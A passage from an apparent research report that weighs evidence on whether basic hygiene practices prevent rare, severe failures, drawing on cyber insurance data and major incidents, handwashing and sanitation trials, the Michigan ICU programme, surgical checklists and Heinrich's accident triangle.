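| At-Bay, all customers | up 7% | up 2% | up 10% |

Coalition suggests that attackers are trying more often but that businesses have gotten better at limiting the damage. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) describes a steady worsening, with both measures at record highs.

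Customer size explains some of the difference. Coalition's average claim was $116,000, so its typical customer is much smaller than a billion-dollar company. But size can't explain all of it, because the two insurers' results also differ for the smallest firms. For businesses with revenue below $25 million, At-Bay's average claim rose 26% to $180,000. Coalition's average claim in that group fell 15% to $77,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026).

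These companies have a commercial interest in what they report. Larger losses help Chubb justify larger premiums. Coalition sells security services as well as insurance, so it benefits if customers believe that such services limit damage. Its announcement of the *2026 Cyber Claims Report* warns that buying more security tools isn't making businesses safer, then explains how Coalition helps. At-Bay stresses the value of having the right insurance partner before an attack. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* finds that containing an attack matters far more than how often attackers try. This agrees with the cascade model, in which barriers have the most influence on the largest losses, but Resilience also sells advice on managing risk this way.

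Policy limits also make insurance data less useful for studying disasters. At-Bay's largest business interruption claim was $5 million, the most the policy would pay, and the company thinks the real loss was probably much higher. An average of such claims leaves out part of the largest losses.

At-Bay's data show how one weakness can affect many firms at once. A single criminal group, Akira, accounted for more than 40% of the insurer's ransomware claims in 2025. Akira looked for firms with SonicWall remote-access equipment and attacked them. About 60% of its victims had leading software for detecting intruders on their machines. Separately, 14% of all At-Bay's claims began with a customer or supplier of the insured firm. At-Bay calls these virtually impossible for the insured firm to prevent, since they start on somebody else's network.

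### How heavy is the tail?

Researchers have estimated the shape of the tail from public records of data breaches, which are not capped by policy limits. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2010) estimated a tail exponent of about 0.7 for the number of people whose details were stolen in each breach. In *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) found an even heavier tail, with an exponent that fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. These exponents are all below 1, so the mean is infinite unless breach size has a maximum. The 2016 paper sets that maximum at about 200 million records for 2015.

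Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) disagreed in *Hype and Heavy Tails*. They analyzed a decade of American breaches and found that a log-normal distribution described the sizes well, meaning that the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Very large breaches are still far more common under this distribution than if the sizes themselves followed a bell curve, but their probability eventually falls faster with size than under any power law, and the mean is always finite. The researchers also found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over the decade. A few enormous breaches had made the problem seem to be getting worse, which should be expected from time to time when the tail is heavy.

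The disagreement matters a great deal for predicting a breach bigger than any so far, but less for judging hygiene. A log-normal tail can leave just as much of the harm in a few events as a Pareto tail, even though its mean is finite. In a log-normal distribution, the largest 1% of events account for a share of the total equal to Φ(σ − 2.33), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the size and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 3, that share is about 75%, compared with 66% for the imaginary company with a Pareto exponent of 1.1.

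Both groups counted stolen records, which are a poor measure of harm. Losing a million email addresses does less damage than losing a thousand medical files, and an attack that shuts down a hospital may involve no stolen records at all. The exponents are therefore not estimates of financial losses.

### Large incidents that began with a missed basic

Several of the most damaging incidents began with a lapse that any hygiene list would cover. Finding this out requires looking at individual incidents, because statistics can't show whether the largest ones start the same way as small ones.

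In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware copied itself from computer to computer through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England, and that basic security practice could have prevented the disruption.

Attackers stole the personal details of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax the same year. They got in through a flaw in a web application, although a patch had been available since March. Equifax's security team had emailed more than 400 people telling them to install the patch within 48 hours, but a later scan for vulnerable systems missed the one the attackers used. Someone checking whether the company had a patching procedure, and whether staff had followed it, might well have been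 satisfied. Once inside, the attackers could reach dozens of other databases because Equifax had not properly divided its network. An expired security certificate had also disabled the equipment that should have detected the stolen data leaving.

Attackers hit Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical payments, with ransomware in February 2024. They had used a stolen password on a remote-access system without multi-factor authentication, as the chief executive of Change's parent company, UnitedHealth, told Congress. Hospitals and pharmacies across the country went weeks without normal payments, and the attack cost UnitedHealth around $3 billion that year alone.

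These cases are the best argument for the broad claim. If the basics had been in place, the initial attacks would probably have failed, and three of the most harmful incidents on record would have been much smaller or would not have happened. But thousands of firms have had an old flaw or an unprotected login and suffered only a minor break-in. These three incidents grew so large because of a worm that could spread by itself, a poorly divided network, and a company on which much of the American health system depended. A hygiene inspection of Change Healthcare could have found the missing login check, but not the country's lack of an adequate substitute for the company.

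### When the update is the problem

In other large incidents, victims were exposed because they followed good security practice. NotPetya began in June 2017, when attackers took over the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax-filing program, and used it to send out malware that destroyed data. A firm that installed the update promptly was following security advice. The malware then spread inside networks through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry and with passwords it collected along the way, so it could also reach computers patched against that flaw. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

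Backups did not work as planned either. Andy Greenberg described in *Wired* (2018) how the shipping company Maersk kept about 150 copies of the central records that controlled access to its network. The copies constantly updated one another, on the assumption that they would not all fail together. NotPetya wiped every copy connected to the network, and the only one left was in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to disconnect it.

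SolarWinds makes software that organisations use to manage their networks. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid a back door in its official updates, and about 18,000 customers installed them. Keeping the software up to date, normally good hygiene, made customers more vulnerable to this attack. The attackers then chose a much smaller number of those customers to spy on, including nine US federal agencies.

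CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 involved no attacker. The company, which makes software that protects computers against intruders, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines needed manual repair. Some customers had chosen to stay a version behind to avoid this sort of accident, but that setting did not cover the kind of file that caused the crash, so their machines crashed too.

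All three were common-cause failures, and each customer had acted sensibly in trusting its supplier's updates. More of the usual hygiene would not have helped much, and CrowdStrike's mistake would have done more damage if more organizations had used the same protective software.

No simple rule deals with both kinds of incident. Trying an update on a few machines first would have caught CrowdStrike's fault within minutes, but probably not the SolarWinds back door, which stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. Testing also delays the repair of known flaws, like the one left open at Equifax. Patching quickly is still the better habit for most firms because attackers use known flaws far more often than they corrupt a supplier, although in rare cases a bad update can do enormous damage.

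Six famous incidents can't be used to estimate what proportion of large losses hygiene would prevent, because people remember them for being unusual. They do show that some of the worst cyber incidents begin with a lapse in basic hygiene and others don't.

### More flaws than fixes

All this evidence comes from a time when finding a serious flaw took skilled people a lot of work, which AI changed in 2026. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by the middle of November. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. According to its figures, attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but because the total has doubled, the number they exploit has doubled too, to roughly 1,400 so far in the year.

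Fixes have not kept pace with the discovery of software flaws. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found in other people's software. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, only about 4% had a fix. The proportion should improve as maintainers work through the reports, but many are volunteers, and AI can produce reports faster than they can read them.

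In the Cyber Essentials study, a missing patch was the reason for 38 of the 40 partial results. At the time, this looked like a modest gap that suppliers would soon close. If attackers can now find the same flaws with the same kind of AI, the wait for a patch becomes the most dangerous period, and even a firm with perfect habits has to wait. Patches also arrive in such large numbers that installing them is harder to treat as an easy routine. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), from Krebs on Security, reports that Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year.

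Because a fixed flaw stays fixed, a few hard years of AI-assisted repair could leave software much safer. Until then, firms will have to rely more on measures that work without a patch. Switching off an unneeded service protects against both its known and unknown flaws, and dividing a network limits what an intruder can do after exploiting either kind.

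## What have public-health hygiene campaigns achieved, and where have they failed?

Public health offers better evidence than cybersecurity of what a hygiene practice can do. Medical researchers have run dozens of trials on handwashing alone, whereas few cyber hygiene measures have gone through a randomised trial. Public health also has centuries of records of rare, severe epidemics.

### What handwashing prevents

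The evidence is strongest for diarrhoea, which killed about 500,000 children under five in 2015. In *Does encouraging people to wash their hands stop them having diarrhoea?*, Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research, reviews 29 randomised trials of programmes that promote handwashing. *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues, 2023) reviews similar trials for coughs, colds and flu. The table gives the main results of both reviews.

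| Illness and setting | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea, schools and nurseries in rich countries | 30% lower | 15% to 42% lower | high |
| Diarrhoea, schools and nurseries in poorer countries | 34% lower | 1% to 57% lower | low |
| Diarrhoea, communities in poorer countries | 29% lower | 19% to 38% lower | moderate |
| Acute respiratory illness | 14% lower | 10% to 19% lower | moderate |
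| Influenza-like illness | 6% lower | 19% lower to 9% higher | low |
| Laboratory-confirmed influenza | 9% lower | 37% lower to 30% higher | low |

Handwashing prevents almost a third of cases of a common childhood illness, which is a very good result for something as cheap as soap. The effect on respiratory illness is smaller, at about 53 fewer people ill in every 1,000. The results for influenza are too imprecise to show whether handwashing helps.

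These trials measure the effect of handwashing campaigns, which differs somewhat from the effect of handwashing itself. In poorer communities, diarrhoea fell by 34% where the organisers gave out free soap. Where they only taught people about handwashing, it fell by 16%, which could have been chance. Jefferson and colleagues report that many participants in the respiratory trials did not follow the researchers' instructions. People who wash their hands properly may therefore get more protection than the average results indicate.

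Some newer trials, however, have been disappointing. *Updating the assumptions on the impact of household water, sanitation and hygiene*, which includes these trials, estimates that promoting handwashing reduces diarrhoea in young children by only 17% (interval 7% to 27%). The usual figure for diarrhoea is still higher. Ross, Bath and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness and benefit-cost analyses of promoting handwashing with soap*, give reductions of 30% for diarrhoea and 17% for respiratory infections.

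Cochrane found no handwashing trial that measured deaths from diarrhoea or followed people for more than a year. So the trials show that handwashing makes ordinary illness less frequent, but not whether it prevents fatal cases.

### The Michigan intensive-care programme

One of the most celebrated hygiene successes of recent decades was in hospitals. Doctors in intensive care often insert a central venous catheter, a tube that runs through a large vein and ends at or near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood along with it. In the early 2000s, these catheters may have caused 80,000 bloodstream infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units.

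Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, worked with 103 units, nearly all of them in Michigan. They asked staff to do five things:

- wash their hands
- use full sterile barriers, such as gowns and drapes, when inserting a catheter
- clean the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine
- avoid inserting the catheter at the groin if possible
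- remove catheters that patients no longer needed

Before the programme, the units averaged 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). Within 18 months the average was 1.4. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units were reporting no infections.

The programme involved much more than the checklist that staff used during the procedure, though people often credit the checklist. Hospitals put all the supplies in one cart. If someone skipped a step, colleagues stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency. The researchers coached a doctor and a nurse from each unit, and *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* reports that every team also had a senior manager and an infection-control specialist. The researchers also wrote to the hospitals' chief executives asking them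 to stock chlorhexidine. Only 19% of the hospitals had been including it in their catheter kits, but six weeks after the letter 64% had it in their carts.

The Michigan teams also received their infection numbers every month, which goes beyond hygiene in the strict sense. If infections had risen in a unit that followed its checklists perfectly, the staff would soon have known that something was wrong.

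The study had no control group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the programme. The missing figures don't seem to explain the result, because the fall was larger among the units with complete data. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, a follow-up by the same team, reported that the improvement lasted three years.

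Other attempts to confirm the effect have had mixed results. *Explaining Matching Michigan* describes a randomised trial outside Michigan in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. It also cites a comparison of 95 Michigan hospitals with 364 others in the region. Deaths in hospital fell more in Michigan, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly faster.

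The English health service ran its own version, Matching Michigan, from 2009 to 2011. Infections in adult units fell by 60%, but the rate fell no faster after staff were trained than before. Hospitals joined in stages, and each new group started at about the rate that the previous group had reached after its training. The programme did not target infections that patients had caught before they entered intensive care, yet these fell at the same pace.

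The five precautions may still have worked in England, where hospitals were already under intense pressure to reduce infections and many had begun using chlorhexidine and sterile drapes before they joined the programme. But without the staged design, the programme would probably have been credited with an improvement that was already happening.

### Three trials in poor villages

Poor rural areas, where children often fall ill from contact with human waste, seem ideal for hygiene campaigns. Between 2012 and 2017 researchers tested this in three very large trials of water, sanitation and hygiene (WASH) programmes. WASH Benefits consisted of twin trials in Bangladesh (Luby, Rahman and colleagues, 2018) and Kenya (Null, Stewart and colleagues, 2018), both published under the title *Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea*. *Independent and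 combined effects of improved water, sanitation, and hygiene* (Humphrey, Mbuya and colleagues, 2018) reported on the third trial, SHINE, in Zimbabwe.

All three teams enrolled pregnant women, randomly assigned groups of neighbouring households to different programmes, and followed the children until they were about 18 months to two years old. Families in the full WASH groups received chlorine for their drinking water, a better latrine, and handwashing stations with soap. In Bangladesh and Kenya, other groups received only one of these. Some groups in each country received food supplements, with or without WASH.

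| | Bangladesh | Kenya | Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women enrolled | 5,551 | 8,246 | 5,280 |
| Households keeping up the handwashing measures | over 90% | over 70% in year 1, under 25% in year 2 | 84% |
| Effect of WASH on diarrhoea | about 40% lower with handwashing alone | none | none |
| Effect of WASH on children's growth | none | none | none |

The most disappointing result was for children's growth. Researchers had hoped that cleaner surroundings would help children grow by preventing constant low-level gut infections. Food supplements made children slightly taller in all three countries, but adding WASH to the supplements made no further difference.

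In Bangladesh, 3.5% of children in the handwashing group had diarrhoea in the previous week, compared with 5.7% in the control group, a reduction of about 40%. Families who received all three WASH measures did no better than those who received only handwashing. Oddly, the rate was also 3.5% among children who received only food supplements. Parents reported the illness themselves and knew which programme they were in, so some may have said what they thought their visitors wanted to hear. But they reported bruises, which no programme should affect, about equally often in every group. Infections with the gut parasite *Giardia* also fell in every WASH group except the one that received only chlorine (Cumming, Arnold and colleagues, 2019, *The implications of three major new trials*). The benefit in Bangladesh was probably real, though perhaps smaller than 40%.

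Low uptake is an obvious explanation for the result in Kenya, where most families had stopped keeping soap at their handwashing stations by the second year. Local women visited families in Bangladesh weekly at first and then fortnightly, whereas visits in Kenya were monthly. But uptake can't explain the result in Zimbabwe, where only 1% of people in the WASH households still defecated in the open, against 41% in the others, yet children had diarrhoea just as often. The weakest point was drinking water. Although 87% of mothers said they treated it, only 58% of the samples tested contained enough chlorine.

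Cumming and colleagues, a group of experts that included leaders of all three trials, think the children could still be infected in too many other ways, through food, soil, flies and animal dung. Some of the most important microbes, such as the parasite *Cryptosporidium*, survive chlorine. In Kenya, none of the programmes reduced the bacteria on children's hands.

Two villages can follow the same hygiene practice equally well and get very different results. Suppose a child can catch an infection through water, hands or soil, and the three routes are independent. In a heavily contaminated village, where each route has an 80% chance of infecting the child in a given month, closing one completely reduces the child's monthly risk only from 99% to 96%. In a cleaner village, where each route has a 5% chance, closing one reduces the risk from 14% to 10%, or by almost a third.

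The trials only partly fit this explanation. The programme worked in Bangladesh, where diarrhoea was uncommon to begin with, and failed in Kenya, where it was common. But it also failed in Zimbabwe, where the rate was only about 9%. Cumming and colleagues conclude that places like these need "transformative WASH", a comprehensive package designed for the local routes of infection. That could include piped water and sewers, which are much more expensive than hygiene habits.

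### How much did clean water do for American cities?

Rich countries built such systems long ago, and their death rates fell enormously in the same period. Economists disagree about how much of the fall was due to clean water.

Cutler and Miller (2005), in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, studied 13 American cities between 1900 and 1936. The cities began filtering and chlorinating their water in different years, so the researchers could check whether deaths fell when each city made the change. They concluded that clean water explained nearly half of the total fall in mortality and about three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality.

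Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) repeated the analysis with 25 cities in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*. They corrected transcription errors in the earlier data and reached a very different conclusion. Filtration reduced infant deaths by about a tenth, but clean water, sewage treatment and stricter milk rules contributed little to the overall decline in mortality. The larger sample and corrected data probably make their study the better guide, although hardly anyone doubts that clean water reduced typhoid.

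Cumming and colleagues warn against crediting any single measure. Chlorination could help American cities only because they had already laid the pipes to distribute the water. Britain's major water reforms began in the 1840s, but infant deaths from diarrhoea were still rising in London in 1900. Municipal water, unlike handwashing, also doesn't depend on residents remembering to do it. So even if Cutler and Miller's estimate were right, most of the credit would belong to engineering rather than to good habits.

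### Rare, severe epidemics

All these campaigns target illnesses that are always present. Deaths from epidemics have a much heavier tail. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) analysed the deaths in 72 epidemics over the past 2,500 years. They estimated a tail exponent below 1, which implies an infinite mean. Even after allowing for the limit set by the size of the population, they concluded that the risk was very large. They argue that planners should use the statistics of extreme events instead of expected averages. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) makes a similar point about early COVID-19 forecasts, many of which gave a single number for something that could vary enormously.

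Another analysis of the same 72 epidemics, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), is more cautious. It fits a power law with an exponent of 0.344 to epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths, which would mean that about 9% of those epidemics kill 33 million people or more. But a log-normal distribution fits nearly as well, as it does for data breaches. Ancient writers were also more likely to record a large plague than a small one, which may make the tail look heavier than it was.

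How much hygiene can do against an epidemic depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people that each case infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Suppose that everyone washed their hands and that this reduced transmission by 14%, the figure in the table for respiratory illness. (The trials measured illness rather than transmission, so this is only an illustration.) The standard epidemic model then gives these results:

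- If R is 1.1, an epidemic would normally infect about 18% of the population. Handwashing lowers R to 0.95, and the epidemic never takes off.
- If R is 3, it would normally infect about 94%. Handwashing lowers R to 2.6, and about 90% still catch the disease.

A habit that prevents a mild epidemic barely affects a fast-spreading one, much as fire crews in the wildfire simulations put out mild fires but not intense ones. Similarly, in the winter of 2020–21, distancing, masks, travel restrictions and handwashing together almost eliminated seasonal flu, while COVID-19, which spreads more easily, kept circulating.

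Weak measures can still be useful because their effects multiply. Jefferson and colleagues note that a combination of measures may bring R below 1 when no single one would. If each measure independently reduced transmission by 14%, it would take eight to bring R from 3 to below 1.

### Cleaning surfaces during COVID-19

The calculation applies only if the practice affects how the disease spreads. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many organisations put great effort into a practice that mostly didn't affect how the virus spread.

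In early 2020, officials told people to protect themselves from COVID-19 by washing their hands and disinfecting whatever others had touched. This advice was reasonable at the time, because the virus could survive for days on plastic and steel in the laboratory and other infections spread from surfaces. The World Health Organization was also confident that the virus did not spread through the air, and on 28 March it posted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" on Twitter.

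Evidence against this was already appearing. On 10 March, 61 people had attended a choir practice in Skagit County, Washington, one of them with symptoms. Investigators later counted 53 confirmed or probable cases in the group. Singing in a closed room could have infected that many people in one evening, but shared surfaces probably could not. In April 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that touching a contaminated surface generally carried less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of infection.

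Ventilation looked more promising. A CDC study of 169 elementary schools in Georgia found that COVID-19 was 39% less common in schools that had improved their ventilation, for example by opening windows. The study was observational, and the schools that improved ventilation may have been more careful in other ways too.

Cleaning continued long after the evidence had changed. New York closed its subway overnight for a year, from May 2020 to May 2021, partly to disinfect the trains. Passengers can see cleaning and managers can confirm it, whereas improving ventilation in an old building may require an engineer. An inspector who checked only whether staff had wiped every handrail could have passed a crowded, poorly ventilated room.

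### Did better sanitation make polio worse?

Surface cleaning was mostly a wasted effort. In the usual account of polio, sanitation worked as people intended and still caused harm.

Poliovirus spreads mainly through human waste. Fewer than one infection in 100 causes paralysis, and antibodies from their mothers give babies some protection for several months after birth. *From Emergence to Eradication* (Nathanson and Kew, 2010) gives the usual explanation of how cleaner cities raised the risk of paralysis. In the dirty cities of the nineteenth century, nearly all babies caught the virus while these antibodies still protected them, and became immune. As cities became cleaner, children first caught the virus when they were older and had lost this protection, so their risk of paralysis was higher.

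A simple model shows how this could happen. If people who are not yet immune catch the virus at a constant rate of λ per year, the share infected by age t is

1 − e^(−λt)

In a dirty city where λ is 2, about 63% of babies are infected within their first six months. If sanitation reduces exposure by 90%, λ falls to 0.2 and only about 10% are infected by that age, but 98% have been infected by age 20. Sanitation therefore prevents hardly any infections and delays most until a more dangerous age.

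The United States had larger polio epidemics as it became cleaner. The worst, in 1952, had nearly 58,000 reported cases, and about 21,000 of them involved paralysis.

*Unraveling the Transmission Ecology of Polio* (Martinez-Bakker, King and Rohani, 2015) disputes this account. It fitted models to records from each American state between the 1930s and the 1950s, and concluded that the epidemics grew because of changes in the birth rate, not better sanitation. More births meant more children without immunity. This is a good explanation for the epidemics of the baby boom, but a weaker one for why large epidemics first appeared around 1900. A second objection is that surveys of lame schoolchildren in Ghana in the 1970s found polio paralysing children about as often as it had in rich countries during bad epidemic years, so poor sanitation had protected them much less than the usual account implies.

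Sanitation probably raised the age at which people caught polio, but it is uncertain how much of the paralysis resulted from this. Even on the least favourable view, cities were right to build sewers, which protected people from typhoid and cholera. Vaccination ended the polio epidemics by making children immune without their having to catch the disease.

### When hygiene campaigns work

Hygiene campaigns are most likely to succeed when people know how the infection spreads, even if they know little else about it. When Semmelweis introduced handwashing in his Vienna maternity clinic in May 1847, nobody had yet shown that bacteria cause disease, but he had worked out that doctors were carrying something on their hands from the autopsy room to the women in labour. The share of the clinic's patients who died fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June.

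Semmelweis could see the effect so soon because the clinic delivered hundreds of babies a month and so many of the mothers had been dying. The Michigan teams could also see results quickly, because their units had been reporting 695 catheter infections a year and a two-thirds reduction meant more than 400 fewer. Feedback is much slower for rare disasters. If a disaster happens about once a century, a precaution that halves the risk and one that does nothing will probably both be followed by decades without a disaster.

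High uptake is also necessary, though Zimbabwe shows that it isn't enough. The campaigns that achieved it usually made the practice easier, by giving out soap or putting the chlorhexidine within reach, instead of just recommending it. They also made repeated visits, which cost money. Null and colleagues doubt that many ordinary programmes could afford to do more than theirs did in Kenya.

Getting people to adopt hygiene habits is harder when the benefit goes to someone else. A nurse's clean hands mainly protect the patient, and a person with a cold who washes their hands mainly protects other people. Individuals therefore have less reason to wash than the benefit to everyone would justify, which is a good argument for common rules and for letting colleagues stop a careless doctor. If enough people wash their hands to bring R, the average number of people each case infects, below 1, they protect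 even those who never wash.

The village trials could not properly test this shared benefit. In Bangladesh, Luby and colleagues found no sign that the programmes protected neighbouring areas, or that handwashing helped other children living around the same courtyard much. However, each local group contained only about eight of the enrolled women, so most of their neighbours carried on as before. A campaign that reached every household in a village might do better, but none of the three teams tried one.

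## Do checklists and fewer small accidents prevent disasters?

Hospitals and industrial companies use routine precautions against failures that can kill someone within minutes. Surgical teams go through checklists, and many companies try to prevent fatal accidents by preventing minor ones. Checklists seem to stop some rare errors. Preventing minor injuries has a weaker record of preventing disasters, especially explosions and nuclear accidents.

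### One checklist, two results

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, allergies, antibiotics and a count of the sponges. The team confirms them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (David Urbach and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison for almost every hospital in the province, using the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

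| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Deaths nearly halved in the eight hospitals. In Ontario, the odds of death fell by 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% lower to 3% higher, so the change could have been due to chance. The Ontario study had 28 times as many patients, easily enough to detect a halving.

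Ontario's patients were safer to begin with, which may explain part of the difference. In Haynes's four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also have been chance. But complications in those four hospitals fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, and Ontario had no comparable improvement. Urbach's team relied on administrative records, which probably miss many complications, whereas each of Haynes's eight hospitals had someone collecting data full time.

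It is also unclear how the checklist worked where it did. Haynes and colleagues tracked six of the safety steps. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if the list works by reminding people of a useful step. At another hospital, staff took all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped, or people may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

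Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the study that staff had probably not really used it. He may well have been right, but this defence of the checklist creates a problem for the hygiene model. If hospitals can report almost perfect compliance with a checklist without following it, reported compliance is poor evidence of safety.

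In a Norwegian trial, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist probably prevents complications when staff use it properly, but just telling them to use it may achieve very little.

### Did wrong-site surgery become rarer?

Complications are common enough for a hospital to count. Operating on the wrong side, the wrong body part or the wrong patient is much rarer. Since July 2004, the Joint Commission has required the American hospitals it accredits to follow its Universal Protocol against such errors. Staff must verify the patient and the procedure, mark the site, and stop for a final "time-out" before the first cut.

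AHRQ's *Wrong-site surgery, retained surgical items, and surgical fires* (2016), a summary by a US government health agency, puts the typical estimate at about one wrong-site operation per 100,000 operations. But *A standardized marking procedure for ENT operations to prevent wrong-site surgery* cites estimates ranging from 0.9 to 45 per 100,000, and explains that the figures come mostly from voluntary reports, insurers and court cases.

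At a rate of one wrong-site operation per 100,000, a hospital that performs 20,000 operations a year would expect one every five years, too few to show whether a new check works. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a check had halved the risk, researchers would need data from nearly five million operations before the change and as many after it. England's hospitals perform about 4.2 million a year in total. Surgical methods and reporting rules change while researchers collect the data.

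The hospitals that treat American military veterans have some of the best records. *Assessment of Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside the Operating Room* (Neily, Soncrant and colleagues, 2018) analysed 6.6 million procedures. Between the early 2000s and 2017, the rate of the most serious errors fell from 1.74 to 0.47 per 100,000. The decline is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and the hospitals were also sharing lessons from past errors and changing their rules.

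The rate of all reported errors in these operating rooms rose over part of the same period, from 0.4 to 0.53 per 10,000. The rise probably came from a new system that required staff to report errors such as implanting a lens after its expiry date, rather than from worse care. Without the 52 expired lenses, the later rate would be just under 0.4.

Cochrane's *Interventions for reducing wrong-site surgery* included only two studies, both of low quality. In one, a university hospital in Illinois had significantly fewer wrong-site brain and spine operations after a protocol began in 2004. However, the rate had already been falling towards zero, and a reanalysis found no clear drop at that point. The English hospital infection programme had the same problem. In the other study, a dental clinic in Taiwan taught junior staff about its own past mistakes, and afterwards they pulled about four or five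 fewer wrong teeth a year.

Malpractice payments are also ambiguous evidence. Bettis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events*, found that the number of payments for operating on the wrong body part fell by about 3.6% a year from 2004 to 2025. But more surgeons now work for hospitals, and payments made only in a hospital's name don't enter this database, so the number could fall even if errors did not. The Joint Commission still received 127 reports of wrong surgery in 2024. According to Bettis and colleagues, no American system combines national coverage, a count of all operations and enough clinical detail to settle the matter.

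### A check just before the harm

Another approach is to examine individual errors and ask whether a check would have stopped them. In *Can the surgical checklist reduce the risk of wrong site surgery*, Panesar, Noble and colleagues (2011) did this for 133 bone and joint surgery incidents that British hospital staff reported in 2008. They judged that the WHO checklist would probably have prevented 10 of the 12 incidents that harmed a patient, but only 18 of the 121 near misses.

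The surgical checklist can stop a severe failure without preventing many of the small ones that precede it. In 101 of the near misses, someone had written the wrong side on a consent form or an operating list. The checklist comes too late to prevent most of these mistakes, but it can catch them before the surgeon cuts, so it is a barrier as well as a routine. A hospital that judged its checklist by the number of near misses might wrongly conclude that it was nearly useless.

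The reviewers had only twelve harmful incidents, which they judged in hindsight from brief reports. AHRQ's *Incidence, patterns, and prevention of wrong-site surgery* (2008) summarises a study of malpractice cases with a less favourable estimate, in which the Universal Protocol might have prevented 62% of the errors.

*Surgeons respond well to wrong site stories* reports that in 48 of 308 cases in veterans' hospitals, the error began outside the steps that the protocol covers, sometimes with a mislabelled tissue sample. *The 5th anniversary of the "Universal Protocol"* cites 31 cases in Pennsylvania in which a formal time-out, the final check, did not prevent the error. Neily and colleagues found that the most common cause of the veterans' hospital errors was a time-out that staff had done incorrectly or left incomplete, and concluded that staff need to do more than complete the steps mechanically.

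### Heinrich's triangle

A wrong-site operation usually harms one patient, while an industrial accident can kill many. For decades, companies have tried to prevent industrial accidents with an idea from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer. In the 1930s he used insurance data to argue that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes how these numbers became the layers of a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

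Safety managers inferred from the triangle that if the ratio of minor to major accidents is steady, preventing minor accidents should prevent major ones in proportion. This reasoning is the best case for hygiene. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* notes that many industries still apply the theory, although critics blame major accidents on poor management systems more than on individual workers' actions.

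Even a steady ratio of minor injuries to deaths would not prove that the method works. Suppose a construction company has 1,000 minor injuries and one death from slips and hand tools, and 50 minor injuries and four deaths from work at height or near power lines. Overall, it has 210 minor injuries for each death. If it prevents 90% of all accidents with slips and hand tools, minor injuries fall by 86% but deaths fall by only 18%. The overall ratio changes because the two kinds of work have different ratios.

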